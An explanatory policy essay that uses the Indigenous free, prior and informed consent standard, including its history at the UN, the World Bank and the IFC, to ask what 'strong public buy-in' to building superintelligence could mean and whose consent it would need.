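# Free, prior and informed consent as a model for public consent to superintelligence

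## Public buy-in for superintelligence and the consent standard for Indigenous peoples

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the human rights standard under which Indigenous peoples may accept or refuse projects and laws that affect them. An Indigenous people gives this consent through its own institutions, without pressure, before the decision is made and with full information about it. Governments, courts, banks and mining companies have spent decades working out what the standard requires, and have often evaded it.

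Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they want to build it. Campaigners now ask that nobody do so without public support, but they have said little about what that support would consist of or how to recognise it. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) could suggest an answer, because people have already tried it on real projects. Applying it to superintelligence is an argument by analogy, not an established view in human rights law or AI governance.

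### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known form of the demand is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank working on AI risk. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. They also require "strong public buy-in", so scientific agreement alone would not be enough to lift the prohibition.

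The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the first to sign, along with five Nobel laureates. It also names people from groups that rarely agree, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had organised an earlier open letter on extinction risk, counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch. An undated count on the Statement's website is 71,390, of whom 5,000 signed through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

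The institute defined superintelligence in the Statement but did not define "strong" or "buy-in". Leaving "buy-in" undefined is odd because, in ordinary use, managers seek buy-in for a plan they have already drawn up, which is much less than asking people whether they want the plan at all. The people behind the Statement do not seem to have settled on one meaning. In the press release, Bengio asks for the public to have "a much stronger say", while Hardin criticises companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK", and presents a US opinion poll as a way of asking. Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and does not mention the public. A government could easily give the public a say or conduct a poll without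 obtaining consent.

Critics immediately objected to a lack of detail in a different part of the Statement. According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy writer Dean Ball and others said that it didn't explain how to carry out a moratorium, and that carrying one out would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a one-sentence text, but the details still have to be worked out, and the terms for ending a prohibition need as much work as the prohibition itself.

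Some lawmakers have also called for a ban. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back it and that the government did not support it. The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate due on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on that subject. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a US bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

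### Where the consent standard comes from

The fullest official interpretation of FPIC is *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Human Rights Council's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. It begins with treaties. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin (Sioux) refers to a requirement of consent, as does the 1876 Treaty No. 6 between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations. States often dishonoured such treaties, and Indigenous peoples often negotiated them under colonial rule, with little power to refuse. Still, the treaties show that both sides accepted that one polity needed the other's agreement.

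FPIC's modern legal foundation is self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status and development. This right grew out of decolonisation, when subjected peoples sought to recover their autonomy and control over their resources. The Expert Mechanism takes it to include being fully informed and able to "freely refuse or accept offers, plans, projects, programmes and proposals". On this reading, FPIC sets out how peoples whom states have long overruled can use a right that belongs to peoples generally, rather than adding a new one, which matters for any attempt to extend FPIC to a wider public.

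The other foundation is much more specific to Indigenous history. Colonial powers justified taking land with theories such as the Doctrine of Discovery, which rested on the belief that Indigenous peoples were inferior beings who could not own land or decide their own futures. The UN's Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination responded in 1997 by calling on states to take no decision directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights and interests without their informed consent. FPIC is therefore partly a remedy for a specific wrong and partly a general principle about who decides, and only the general principle has an obvious application to AI.

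### The two main texts

The consent standard rests mainly on two international instruments. The older is the International Labour Organization's Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention of 1989 (ILO 169). It is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it, and ratification is most widespread in Latin America. Its central requirement is consultation. The drafting record suggests that the negotiators did not specifically address self-determination, and some governments have since read the convention as requiring little more than talks. The Expert Mechanism considers that reading too narrow. It finds elements of a consent requirement in the convention and points to article 35, under which the convention may not reduce rights that peoples hold under other instruments.

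The newer text is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. UNDRIP is not a treaty, so states do not ratify it and it does not bind them as a convention does. Its force comes from the human rights treaties it draws on and from the institutions that have adopted its wording, including national courts and several development lenders. For example, the Supreme Court of Belize cited article 32 when it ruled that the failure to obtain consent before granting concessions was unlawful.

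Six of UNDRIP's articles deal with FPIC.

| Article | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Relocation | Moving a people off its lands or territories |
| 11 | Culture | Cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property, including what others took without consent |
| 19 | Law and administration | Adopting and carrying out laws or administrative measures that affect a people |
| 28 | Lost land | Restitution or other redress for land that others took, occupied or damaged without consent |
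| 29 | Hazardous materials | Storing such materials on a people's lands or territories |
| 32 | Projects | Projects that affect a people's lands, territories or other resources, such as mines |

These articles vary in how firmly they require consent. The Expert Mechanism treats consent as required for relocation and for the storage of hazardous materials, but says only that it "may be required" for laws and projects, depending on how seriously they affect the people concerned. Article 28 covers past actions and gives a people a claim against whoever acted without its consent. None of the six articles mentions individuals. The right belongs to the people as a body, so a company cannot satisfy it by collecting individual signatures.

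Article 19 is probably the most suggestive for superintelligence, since it is not confined to land. It could also apply directly. The Expert Mechanism notes that matters of broad application "may affect indigenous peoples in ways not felt by others in society", and a national law licensing superintelligence could be one such matter. Indigenous peoples would then have a claim to be asked that does not depend on analogy, whatever the rest of the public was owed.

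### What the four words mean

The Expert Mechanism gives each word a separate content:

- *Free* means that nobody intimidates, coerces or manipulates the people, and that the people choose their own representatives and help to direct the process.
- *Prior* means that talks begin while the project is still at the design stage, before any decision allowing it to proceed, and leave enough time for the people to decide in their own way.
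- *Informed* means that the people receive an accurate and objective account, in a language they understand, of the project's purpose, size, pace, reversibility and possible harms.
- *Consent* means an explicit statement of agreement, which the people may withhold and which counts only if it was also free, prior and informed.

The last condition rules out much that might otherwise pass for agreement. James Anaya, a former UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, wrote that consent is not simply a "yes" to a predetermined decision. A general statement of support falls short of the standard if it does not cover the project's separate phases, or its entire scope and impact. Consent also does not last indefinitely, so the parties are supposed to set dates for reviewing and renewing what they agreed. A survey majority in favour of "advanced AI" would fail several of these requirements,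 because no one would have told the respondents what they were agreeing to or would have to consult them again when the plans changed.

### Consultation and consent

A duty to consult requires a government to inform people, hear them and negotiate in good faith, but not to obtain their agreement. Suppose a government wants to build a dam that would flood a valley where an Indigenous people lives. Officials present the plans, listen to objections for a year, lower the dam by ten metres and offer compensation, but the people still refuse. If the government only had to consult, it has met its duty and may build. If it needed consent, the refusal is an obstacle to building the dam, though lawyers dispute whether it amounts to a veto.

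A duty to consult and a duty to obtain consent may look the same until an Indigenous people refuses. The Expert Mechanism describes consultation as negotiation aimed at consent, in which the people can influence the outcome and propose their own alternative. A government that holds a hearing to announce its decision has not met even the duty to consult. But the quality of the talks does not determine what happens if they fail.

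States can blur the distinction between participation and consent to their own advantage. In the case of Jovsset Ánte Iversen Sara, a Sami reindeer herder, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation to support its finding that national legislation complied with international law, although the Parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism saw a danger in this reasoning, because a people that expects to refuse consent has a reason to stay away if taking part can later count in the state's favour.

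About 156 consultations took place in Colombia between 1991 and 2012. Indigenous peoples opposed the proposal in three cases out of ten, yet 95 per cent of projects reached what Colombia's national human rights institution called favourable outcomes. Negotiation may have won over most of the opponents, or projects may have gone ahead against their will. The Expert Mechanism received these figures in separate submissions and does not explain for whom the outcomes were favourable. A high approval rate after consultation is therefore poor evidence that the people consulted agreed.

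In form, the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence ask for something closer to consent than to consultation, because the prohibition would remain until the public bought in. They use "buy-in", which is a vaguer term than "consent". A government could hold public hearings on superintelligence, publish every objection and then license a company to build it. The public would have had the stronger say that Bengio asked for, but it would not necessarily have bought in.

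### Why the comparison is tempting

In a typical FPIC case, an outside party plans a large project, such as a mine or a dam, in a place where other people live. Those people did not ask for the project, will bear much of the damage, and may receive little of the profit. Some of the damage, such as the flooding of a valley, may be permanent. Campaigners describe superintelligence in much the same way. They say a few companies are pursuing a project whose consequences everyone else would have to live with, possibly for good.

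The stakes overlap too. The Expert Mechanism says that consent is required on matters of fundamental importance to a people's "rights, survival, dignity and well-being". The dangers listed above the Future of Life Institute's Statement include the loss of civil liberties, dignity and control, and possible human extinction. If those fears are even partly justified, it is hard to see why a village should have a right to refuse a copper mine while humanity has no right to refuse superintelligence. The strength of the claim to consent depends on the size of the effect, so someone who thinks the fears are fanciful will find the comparison much less compelling.

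Several differences weigh against copying FPIC in full, though its procedure still offers lessons. FPIC protects peoples who have their own institutions and a special relationship to particular land, and the Expert Mechanism treats rights over land as an integral part of the standard. Humanity has no council that could sign an agreement with an AI company. The company's engineers also belong to the public whose consent they would be seeking, whereas a mining firm usually comes from outside the community. And a standard that Indigenous peoples won as a remedy for dispossession could lose some of its force if everyone claimed it.

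The Indigenous consent standard transfers most readily as a list of decisions. Anyone who wanted to turn "strong public buy-in" into a working process would have to name the rights-holders, meaning the people entitled to give or refuse consent. These might be the voters of the country where the developer is based, or everyone alive. They would have to decide whether the likely effects call for consultation or for consent, and whether a company must ask before it trains a system or only before it releases one. They would need rules on what the developer must disclose and who pays for independent advice. They would also have to fix the method of counting before the count begins. The Expert Mechanism advises Indigenous peoples to settle at the outset how they will decide collectively, including the threshold that indicates consent, and "strong public buy-in" doesn't specify a threshold. Finally,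 the process would need a rule for what happens if the public refuses, and another for a company that has already built the system without asking.

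## How development banks moved from consultation to consent

UNDRIP sets standards for states, so it is of little direct use to a people facing a private mining company. Development banks gave the consent standard a more practical form. They lend for public purposes, mostly in poorer countries, and attach conditions to their loans. Those conditions can require a company to get the consent of the people who live on the land.

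The World Bank Group wrote the most influential of these conditions. Within the Group, the World Bank lends to governments, and the International Finance Corporation (IFC) lends to companies and buys shares in them. In 2004 the Group's board considered requiring consent but settled for consultation. The IFC has required consent in some circumstances since 2012, and the World Bank since 2018.

### The Extractive Industries Review

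In 1982 the World Bank became the first multinational development bank to adopt a policy on Indigenous peoples (Baker 2013, *Why the IFC's Free, Prior, and Informed Consent Policy Does Not Matter*). A 1991 directive called for their informed participation in projects but did not give them the power to refuse. By 2000 campaigners were attacking the World Bank Group's support for oil, gas and mining, and its president, James Wolfensohn, promised a review. Emil Salim, a former Indonesian environment minister, led it.

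Salim held workshops in five countries. Some campaigners walked out of one, calling the process a public relations stunt, but his final report for the Extractive Industries Review, *Striking a Better Balance* (2003), included much of what they wanted. It recommended that companies obtain FPIC from Indigenous peoples and any other local communities that a project directly affected.

The Review justified consent for Indigenous peoples as an internationally guaranteed right. For other communities, it justified agreement as part of a company's "social license", meaning public acceptance of its operations. Social license is the more useful idea for superintelligence because it applies to people who are not Indigenous. It is also weaker, because a company that can operate without public acceptance does not need to seek it.

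Salim thought of consent as a negotiation rather than a one-off yes-or-no vote, and he ruled out a veto for any single person or group. The affected communities would have enough leverage to set conditions, and the company would have to offer them terms good enough that they would prefer the project to go ahead. The company would also pay for independent facilitators.

### Consultation with the same initials

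In April 2004 Wolfensohn spoke in favour of FPIC. But Rashad Kaldany, head of the Bank's oil, gas and mining unit, would not commit to it, according to Friends of the Earth International's *World Bank president endorses community rights over oil, mining and gas* (2004). Industry and governments had "flatly rejected" the Review's conclusions by that February, according to Mines and Communities' press article *World Bank has problem finding common cause with EIR*.

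Another article on the Mines and Communities website argued against the proposal. It said that rich countries would never have built a road if every part of a community had to show a benefit first, and that the rule might stop "wholly accountable governments" from carrying out projects key to national development. The first objection is fair against the Review's requirement that every affected group benefit, but weaker against its consent rule, since Salim had ruled out a veto for any one group. The second is harder to answer. An elected government would probably raise it about superintelligence too, and say that voters had already chosen who decides.

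The Bank's managers proposed something weaker than consent. Their draft response of July 2004, which appears in Bretton Woods Project's *Bank response to oil, gas and mining review completely inadequate* (2004), offered "free, prior and informed consultation" leading to "broad community acceptance". The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, supported screening projects in advance for local acceptance, but its *U.S. Department of Treasury Statement* (2004) did not mention consent. On 3 August the board broadly agreed to the managers' plans, and the IFC (2004) announced free, prior and informed consultation "leading to broad community support".

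The new phrase, "free, prior and informed consultation", has the same initials as free, prior and informed consent. Twenty years later, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2024) lists both terms and abbreviates the consultation term as "FPICon" to distinguish them.

A bank that strictly required broad community support might have turned down many of the same projects as one that required consent, but the bank itself decided whether the support existed. Critics cited by Baker complained that the IFC did not explain what it took as a sign of consent and gave communities too little say. In the U.S. Treasury's *IFC Policy Review*, the US government asked the IFC to publish the analysis behind its findings of broad support. The Statement on Superintelligence's condition of "strong public buy-in" has the same weakness. If the Statement became law as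 it stands, whoever was responsible for lifting the prohibition would also decide whether the public had bought in.

### What changed the lenders' minds

The World Bank wrote the consultation rule into its policy for governments in 2005. The IFC put it into the first version of Performance Standard 7 (PS7), its rule on Indigenous peoples, in 2006, where it lasted less than six years.

Part of the pressure for consent was commercial. Large mines and dams are often funded through project finance, in which lenders are repaid from the project's own revenue, so a blockade that stops the work also threatens the loan. Baker describes how companies began in the 1990s to treat local opposition as a business risk. A company with the community's consent could, at least in theory, expect fewer delays.

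UNDRIP also gave development banks a political reason to require consent. In a 2009 report on its standards, which Baker quotes, the IFC acknowledged that advocacy groups now expected development banks to adopt consent. It said that it had limited experience with Indigenous peoples and needed to learn whether consent was "materially different" from what PS7 already required. This was an odd plea from an institution of its standing, given that the Inter-American Development Bank had required informed consent to resettle Indigenous peoples since 1998.

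During the revision that followed, Indigenous representatives asked the IFC for a consent rule, while clients and industry groups asked it to limit the rule's scope. In May 2011 the board voted to require FPIC from January 2012, but only in specified circumstances. Baker attributes the rule more to the campaigners than to any change in the IFC's views. Baker also expected it to amount to consultation "plus", in which companies would hold better talks and record the results, and the IFC would then presume that the people had consented.

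Many other lenders also use the IFC's standards. *IFC standards review is chance for more responsible global finance* (Geary and Willis, 2025) reports that more than 120 financial institutions align with them, and the IFC estimates that they influenced $4.5 trillion of finance in emerging markets over a decade. Many private banks follow the standards through the Equator Principles, a voluntary code that ten banks adopted in 2003. Members agree to lend only to projects that meet the code. Several banks usually share a large loan, so one member can raise the standard for the whole project.

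The Equator Principles' *Evaluating Projects with Affected Indigenous People* (2020) sets out how a bank decides whether to lend. The bank checks whether the company followed an FPIC process where one was necessary and whether this led to an agreement consistent with PS7. It then assesses the protections and benefits on offer. Baker considered the Principles vague and doubted that a bank would face any real penalty for ignoring them. The Principles expressly give no rights to anyone, so an affected people cannot sue a bank under them.

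### PS7 as a procedure

IFC's *Performance Standard 7* (2012) puts the work on the client, meaning the company that receives the finance. The client has to go through five steps:

1. *Identify the peoples.* The client looks for Indigenous communities throughout the area that the project may affect. PS7 has no fixed definition of them. It lists characteristics that a group may have in varying degrees: an identity that its members claim and others recognise, a collective attachment to particular land, separate institutions and a distinct language.
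2. *Test for the triggers.* The client needs consent if the project would harm land or natural resources that the people own by tradition or use by custom, if it would relocate them from such land, or if it would significantly affect cultural heritage that is critical to their identity. Commercial use of their knowledge or practices also requires consent. Once a trigger applies, the client must bring in outside experts to help identify the risks.
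3. *Agree on a process.* The two sides settle how they will negotiate. The client has to work with the people's representative bodies, such as village councils, and leave enough time for them to decide.
4. *Negotiate in good faith.* The talks cover the project's design, how the client will carry it out and what it expects the effects to be.
5. *Document the agreement.* The client keeps a record of the process that both sides accepted and evidence that they agreed. PS7 does not require unanimity.

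If no trigger applies, the client still has to consult the people and involve them in planning, but it doesn't need their consent.

The client therefore decides at the second step whether it needs consent, subject to the IFC's review, and it has an interest in finding that it doesn't. An AI developer would have the same conflict of interest if it assessed whether its own next system was dangerous enough to need public approval.

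The last step has a different weakness. *FPIC at the IFC* (Salcito, 2020) points out that PS7 defines consent through the record of a negotiation and an agreement, and that the IFC does not separately check whether the agreement was free, prior or informed. The IFC's guidance note tells clients to provide enough information and time, but it is not binding. If a project would relocate people, the client "will not proceed with the project" without FPIC. In the other cases where PS7 requires consent, it does not specify what happens if the client fails to obtain it.

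### The World Bank's Standard 7

The World Bank took longer than the IFC to adopt consent, probably because its borrowers are governments, which also sit on its board. IILJ's *Empowering the Inspection Panel* (2016) recounts that the Bank announced a review of its safeguards in 2012. A 2014 draft introduced both consent and a way for governments to avoid the whole standard.

The Forest Peoples Programme (2015), which campaigns for forest peoples' rights, reproduced this opt-out. A borrower could request an "alternative approach" if identifying Indigenous groups would risk "exacerbating ethnic tension or civil strife" or would conflict with the national constitution. In Global Issues' *World Bank Board Declines to Revise Controversial Draft Policies* (2014), the Bank's chief environmental and social standards officer, Mark King, defended the draft, saying it strengthened existing policy. The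 Forest Peoples Programme's director, Joji Carino, said the opt-out would undermine international human rights law.

Klemm reported during the review that African governments disliked the term "indigenous" and the rights it implied. The World Bank accommodated them by choosing the name "Indigenous Peoples/Sub-Saharan African Historically Underserved Traditional Local Communities", which appears in its *ESF Guidance Note 7*. The board also made exceptions for individual projects, and in March 2016 it waived the existing Indigenous policy for one in Tanzania. The United States abstained and complained that the Bank had offered little justification, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Renewed warnings over World Bank safeguards dilution* (2016).

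The meaning of consent was also in dispute. The Bank reported that a meeting of African governments and experts had generally accepted "broad community support" as a working definition. UN experts on Indigenous rights replied that the participants had not accepted that definition, according to Intercontinental Cry, a news site on Indigenous affairs.

Standard 7, which came into force in 2018, was a step forward in principle, but Amnesty International had identified a drawback while the Bank was still drafting it. The older policy required broad community support for every activity that affected Indigenous peoples. The new one required consent only for certain effects, and the borrower made the first judgement of how serious they were. A consent rule for superintelligence could involve the same trade-off. A legislature might require strong public consent but apply the rule so narrowly that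 no developer ever acknowledged building a system it covered.

### The NomoGaia audit

In 2020 NomoGaia, a non-profit that studies the effects of business on human rights, examined how companies had used PS7 in its first eight years. Salcito, who wrote the study, compared the documents for each project in the IFC's public database with PS7's triggers.

The IFC had made 2,116 investments and applied PS7 to 47 of them. Salcito found that Indigenous peoples were present in 29 of the 47. At least one trigger applied in 19 of these projects, and four of those had a documented negotiation with all the relevant Indigenous groups. In the other ten of the 29, Salcito found no record that anyone had checked for the triggers.

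The figure of 2,116 makes PS7 look rarer than it was, because the IFC applies its performance standards only to medium- or high-risk investments. PS7 applied to about 5 per cent of the 956 projects to which the IFC applied its general standard on risk management, which is a fairer comparison.

The audit has other limits. Salcito relied on published records and treated consent as absent if no agreement had been published. The IFC said that it held agreements but would not release them. That probably explains little of the gap, since Salcito reports that the unpublished documents mattered in only four projects and that the IFC had not required FPIC in the rest. Salcito and the IFC mainly disagree about whether the IFC should have required it. The audit also covers only investments that the IFC made, so it might miss projects that the IFC dropped after a people refused. The published breakdown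 of the 19 adds up to 18.

Clients and the IFC gave many reasons for not seeking consent, and Salcito found most of them hard to square with PS7.

| Reason for not seeking consent | Example | What PS7 provides, on Salcito's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Families held individual title to their land | UltraTech cement works, India | Unclear for land, but harm to livelihoods or heritage still calls for consent |
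| All rural land was collective or state property, so none of it was customary | Zhaoheng hydropower, China | Customary use counts even without legal title |
| Too few Indigenous households | FRV solar park, India (two households) | No minimum number |
| The state did not class the people as Indigenous | Klabin pulp mills, Brazil | Communities identify themselves |
| National law already set out a process | Elecnorte power line, Colombia | The client must meet PS7 as well as national law |
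| Oil exploration was only temporary | President Energy, Paraguay | Consent covers the design stage too |

Some clients had also begun work before the IFC invested, when it was too late for prior consent.

Some of these reasons contradict one another. Families in India were excluded because they held individual title to their land, while families in China were excluded because they did not. At the OCL cement works in India, the IFC's documents also cited the poor state of the people's shared forests as a reason consent was unnecessary. The company's consultants found that local communities believed a children's park would be built.

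Relying on national law led to one of the clearest failures. Colombian law requires consultation and expressly denies communities a veto. The company behind the Elecnorte line, which would affect 170 Indigenous communities, claimed they had freely consented. The communities went to court alleging fraud, and the court ordered a new consultation.

The best case was the Upper Trishuli hydroelectric project in Nepal. It displaced only 12 families and stood on government-owned forest land. Other companies had been excused from seeking consent on similar grounds, but this one negotiated with ten communities, and its consultant worked with a national federation of Indigenous organisations. At a ceremony led by lamas and shamans, the communities gave the company a signed statement of consent. Salcito could find no clear difference between this project and others where companies had bypassed FPIC.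 Whether a company sought consent seems to have depended a good deal on who was applying the rule.

The IFC agreed with most of Salcito's recommendations, including more openness about its FPIC decisions, but did not promise to carry them out. It denied missing cases where it should have required consent, and said that most projects affecting Indigenous peoples met none of the triggers. It also told NomoGaia that it checks for itself whether PS7 applies, whatever the situation in the host country. NomoGaia's later report *Missing PS7* argued that the audit had understated the problem, because the IFC had never applied PS7 to investments affecting "dozens, if not hundreds" of Indigenous communities. Even if the IFC was right about every exemption, companies documented a full FPIC negotiation in only four projects in eight years.

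### The rules in 2026

The 2012 version of PS7 is still in force. The IFC began its first revision in 2025, according to Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?* The IFC expects to finish preliminary discussions in December 2026 and open public consultation on a first draft in January 2027. Civil society groups have asked for stronger FPIC requirements, according to an IFC summary (2026). Accountability Console's *IFC's safeguard for forced displacement needs a makeover* reports that some of these groups say the main question is whether companies and lenders apply the safeguards at all.

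Campaigners have also revived "broad community support", the phrase the World Bank Group chose instead of consent in 2004. Inclusive Development International's *A stronger sustainability framework at the International Finance Corporation* sets out a proposal from May 2026 to make this support a condition of high-risk projects. The IFC would have to confirm that a project had it before approving and paying out the money, and the client would have to keep it for the life of the project. Communities would also have their own technical and legal advisers, and clients would pay for them at arm's length. For communities that are not Indigenous and have no claim to FPIC, this would be stronger than the present rule. The proposal is probably the closest thing in development finance to a detailed version of public buy-in.

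Other lenders have also brought in new rules. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's requirements, in force since 2025, include FPIC for Indigenous peoples. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) approved a new framework in November 2024. The ADB (2025) expected the framework to take effect on 1 January 2026, with the 2009 policy still covering projects whose concept notes the bank had already approved. ADB's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2024) uses the term FPIC and includes a standard on Indigenous peoples. *Is ADB transforming its approach to indigenous peoples* (2025), an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, welcomed the greater recognition of their rights but made its praise conditional on the bank genuinely applying the rules. The World Bank has been using an interim procedure since January 2026 and plans to revise it again, according to its *Environmental and Social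 Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026).

### What gave the rule force

A lender has the most power over a company before it pays out the money, while the company still needs its approval. Afterwards, the lender needs the project to succeed to get its money back. A lender can also lose its influence by leaving. In Papua New Guinea, the IFC required an oil exploration company to begin an FPIC process but then ended the relationship, so it could no longer insist that the company finish the process.

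The IFC sends projects that might need FPIC to senior managers for review, and Salcito warned that this discourages loan officers from applying PS7. Baker wanted to put social and environmental commitments into the project's contracts, so that a company that broke them could be in default on its loan.

People whom a project has already harmed can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel or the IFC's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which the IFC describes as independent. After the ombudsman investigated a power line in Panama, the IFC drew up an action plan. The investigation report came out in February 2022, and more than two years later IFC's *Third Management Progress Report* (2024) was still tracking the plan's progress. In its comments on a draft IFC policy, *IFC/MIGA draft Approach to Remedial Action* (2023), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) called the "remedy gap", the shortfall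 in redress for people whom projects harm, "significant".

### Whether AI's funders or chip suppliers could do the same

AI developers also depend on outsiders for capital and advanced chips, which few companies can supply in the amounts needed to train the largest models. Investors or suppliers could in principle refuse to deal with any company that tried to build superintelligence without public consent.

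Investors look like the weaker candidates for enforcing a consent requirement. A developer that one fund turns away may find another, and a successful developer can pay for some of its work out of revenue. Investors who have bought shares usually can't ask the developer for their money back. The commercial argument for consent may also be less persuasive, because a developer can often put its computers somewhere else, while a mine can't move away from the people who object to it.

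Chip suppliers have more leverage because developers have fewer alternatives. But a supplier that sells a chip outright gives up most of its control on delivery. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, keep more control because they can cut off a customer mid-project, much as a bank can hold back the next instalment of a loan. Either kind of supplier would lose business by refusing a customer, possibly to a rival. A government could remove that problem by making proof of consent a legal condition of supplying chips or computing power above a certain scale.

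A complaint body would be easier to copy. Investors or cloud companies could set up an independent office to hear complaints that a developer had gone ahead without consent, and agree in advance to suspend funding or service if the office upheld one.

None of these companies has the public mandate of a development bank. Governments own the World Bank Group, so campaigners could press it through them, and after 2007 they could point to UNDRIP as the standard it should meet. A chip supplier asked to insist on "strong public buy-in" would have no comparable text to apply, so it would have to invent its own test of public support, with a large sale depending on the result.

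## Deciding whose consent is needed

Anyone seeking consent to superintelligence first has to decide whom to ask. Under FPIC, the rights-holder is the Indigenous people that a project would affect. Public consent to superintelligence would involve far more people, and a right with such a specific history may not extend to all of them. Whether it does depends on why Indigenous peoples have the right and whether those reasons apply to everyone else.

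### Why Indigenous peoples have the right

According to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, FPIC is founded on self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination, and it has three purposes: to restore Indigenous peoples' control over their land, to restore their cultural integrity, and to redress the imbalance of power between them and states.

Self-determination applies most readily to the general public. The UN covenant on civil and political rights and the one on economic, social and cultural rights both give it to "all peoples", so the people of Portugal or Kenya have it too.

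It is less certain that building superintelligence would affect that right. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, give one reason to think it would, based on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Such a system would probably be better than most people at making and enforcing rules. Clubs, workplaces and government agencies would be tempted to let it do so, and eventually to let it choose their priorities as well. Citizens could gradually lose their democracy, perhaps irreversibly, even if no AI system rebelled. This is a forecast of what people would be tempted to do, and a country could pass laws against handing over such powers. But if the forecast is even roughly right, a decision to build the system is also a decision about how a people will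 govern itself.

Self-determination could also support the other side. If American voters approved superintelligence, they could say they were exercising their right to decide their own development. Other peoples would reply that this right doesn't allow Americans to decide everyone else's. That is a good reply, but it means the rights-holders are all the peoples of the world, not just the voters of one country.

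The argument from racial discrimination does not apply to superintelligence. AI companies may ignore the public, but they don't justify doing so with a theory of racial inferiority, which is how colonial powers justified taking Indigenous land.

Control of land is also a poor fit, although the Expert Mechanism holds that there can be no FPIC without rights to land. A mining company needs the land where a people lives, but an AI company can affect people without using theirs. People living next to a proposed data centre might have a land-based claim, but it would concern the building and its use of water, not the models inside it. Article 11 of UNDRIP covers cultural property taken without consent, and campaigners could argue that companies similarly took the public's writing and pictures to train their models. But that claim would be about the data, and it would apply equally to a harmless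 chatbot.

The imbalance of power that FPIC addresses exists in part with AGI. A few people at a few companies are deciding whether to build it, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They doubt that a board of directors can represent the societies that the technology would change. But Indigenous peoples are usually minorities whom the rest of the electorate can outvote, and FPIC protects them from decisions that a government makes in the name of the majority. Ordinary legislation is already supposed to give the majority the protection from a few companies' decisions that public buy-in would provide.

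The imbalance is much greater for people outside the countries where the developers are based. Someone in Kenya can't vote in a US election, and Kenya's parliament can't stop a company from training a model in Texas. If a lack of power is a reason to require someone's consent, a Kenyan's claim is stronger than an American's.

### Consent by a people and by its members

FPIC belongs to a people as a body. The Expert Mechanism says that turning it into an individual right would defeat its purpose, because collective rights help protect a people from forced assimilation. Suppose a mining company offers each family in a valley money to leave, and each accepts because it fears being left behind if the others go. The people would lose its valley without ever deciding as a group to give it up.

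Medical research asks each participant for consent. *Articulating ‘free, prior and informed consent’ (FPIC) for engineered gene drives* (George, Kuiken and Delborne, 2019) connects this practice with the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics that treats each person as an autonomous decision-maker. One patient can refuse an experimental drug while another takes it. Individual consent doesn't work for a technology released into a shared environment, such as a genetic change designed to spread through wild mosquitoes, because nobody can opt out alone. Some researchers therefore propose "community authorization" instead of asking each person.

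If superintelligence had the effects that campaigners fear, no individual could opt out of it. Requiring every individual's consent would give each person a veto, so only collective consent could realistically lead to approval.

A collective decision needs an institution that can make it. The Expert Mechanism warns that dealing with the wrong representatives can undermine any consent they give. It acknowledges that the right representatives can be hard to identify, especially where colonial rule weakened a people's institutions or scattered its members. The state may then have to help rebuild those institutions.

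The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives two contrasting examples in its manual *Free Prior and Informed Consent* (2016). In 2013 the Supreme Court of India affirmed that village councils had the final say over a proposed bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills, which are sacred to the Dongria and Kutia Kondh peoples. Twelve councils met over more than a month, and the court kept the mine's backers away from the meetings. The councils unanimously rejected the mine. In the other example, the project manager of an organisation providing aid after a flood thought FPIC was complete because a regional administrative authority had agreed to the work. Technical officers had to explain that the authority's letter was no substitute for asking the Indigenous community.

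Humanity has no equivalent of the Niyamgiri councils. The UN General Assembly comes closest, but its members are governments, some of which were not freely elected. For many people, its approval would be about as good evidence of their consent as the regional authority's letter.

It is also doubtful that humanity counts as a "people" in international law. Only peoples have collective rights under that law, according to Amnesty International's *Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025), a guide for researchers. Residents of a town or members of a religious minority may campaign together, but they hold their rights as individuals.

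A more promising approach would be to treat humanity as many peoples, each with its own institutions. FPIC already allows for this, since a developer whose project affects several Indigenous peoples may have to negotiate with each of them. For superintelligence, a freely elected parliament would be an obvious institution to ask. This would leave out people who live under dictatorships, including in some countries with their own AI developers. It also wouldn't settle what should happen if some countries agreed and others refused.

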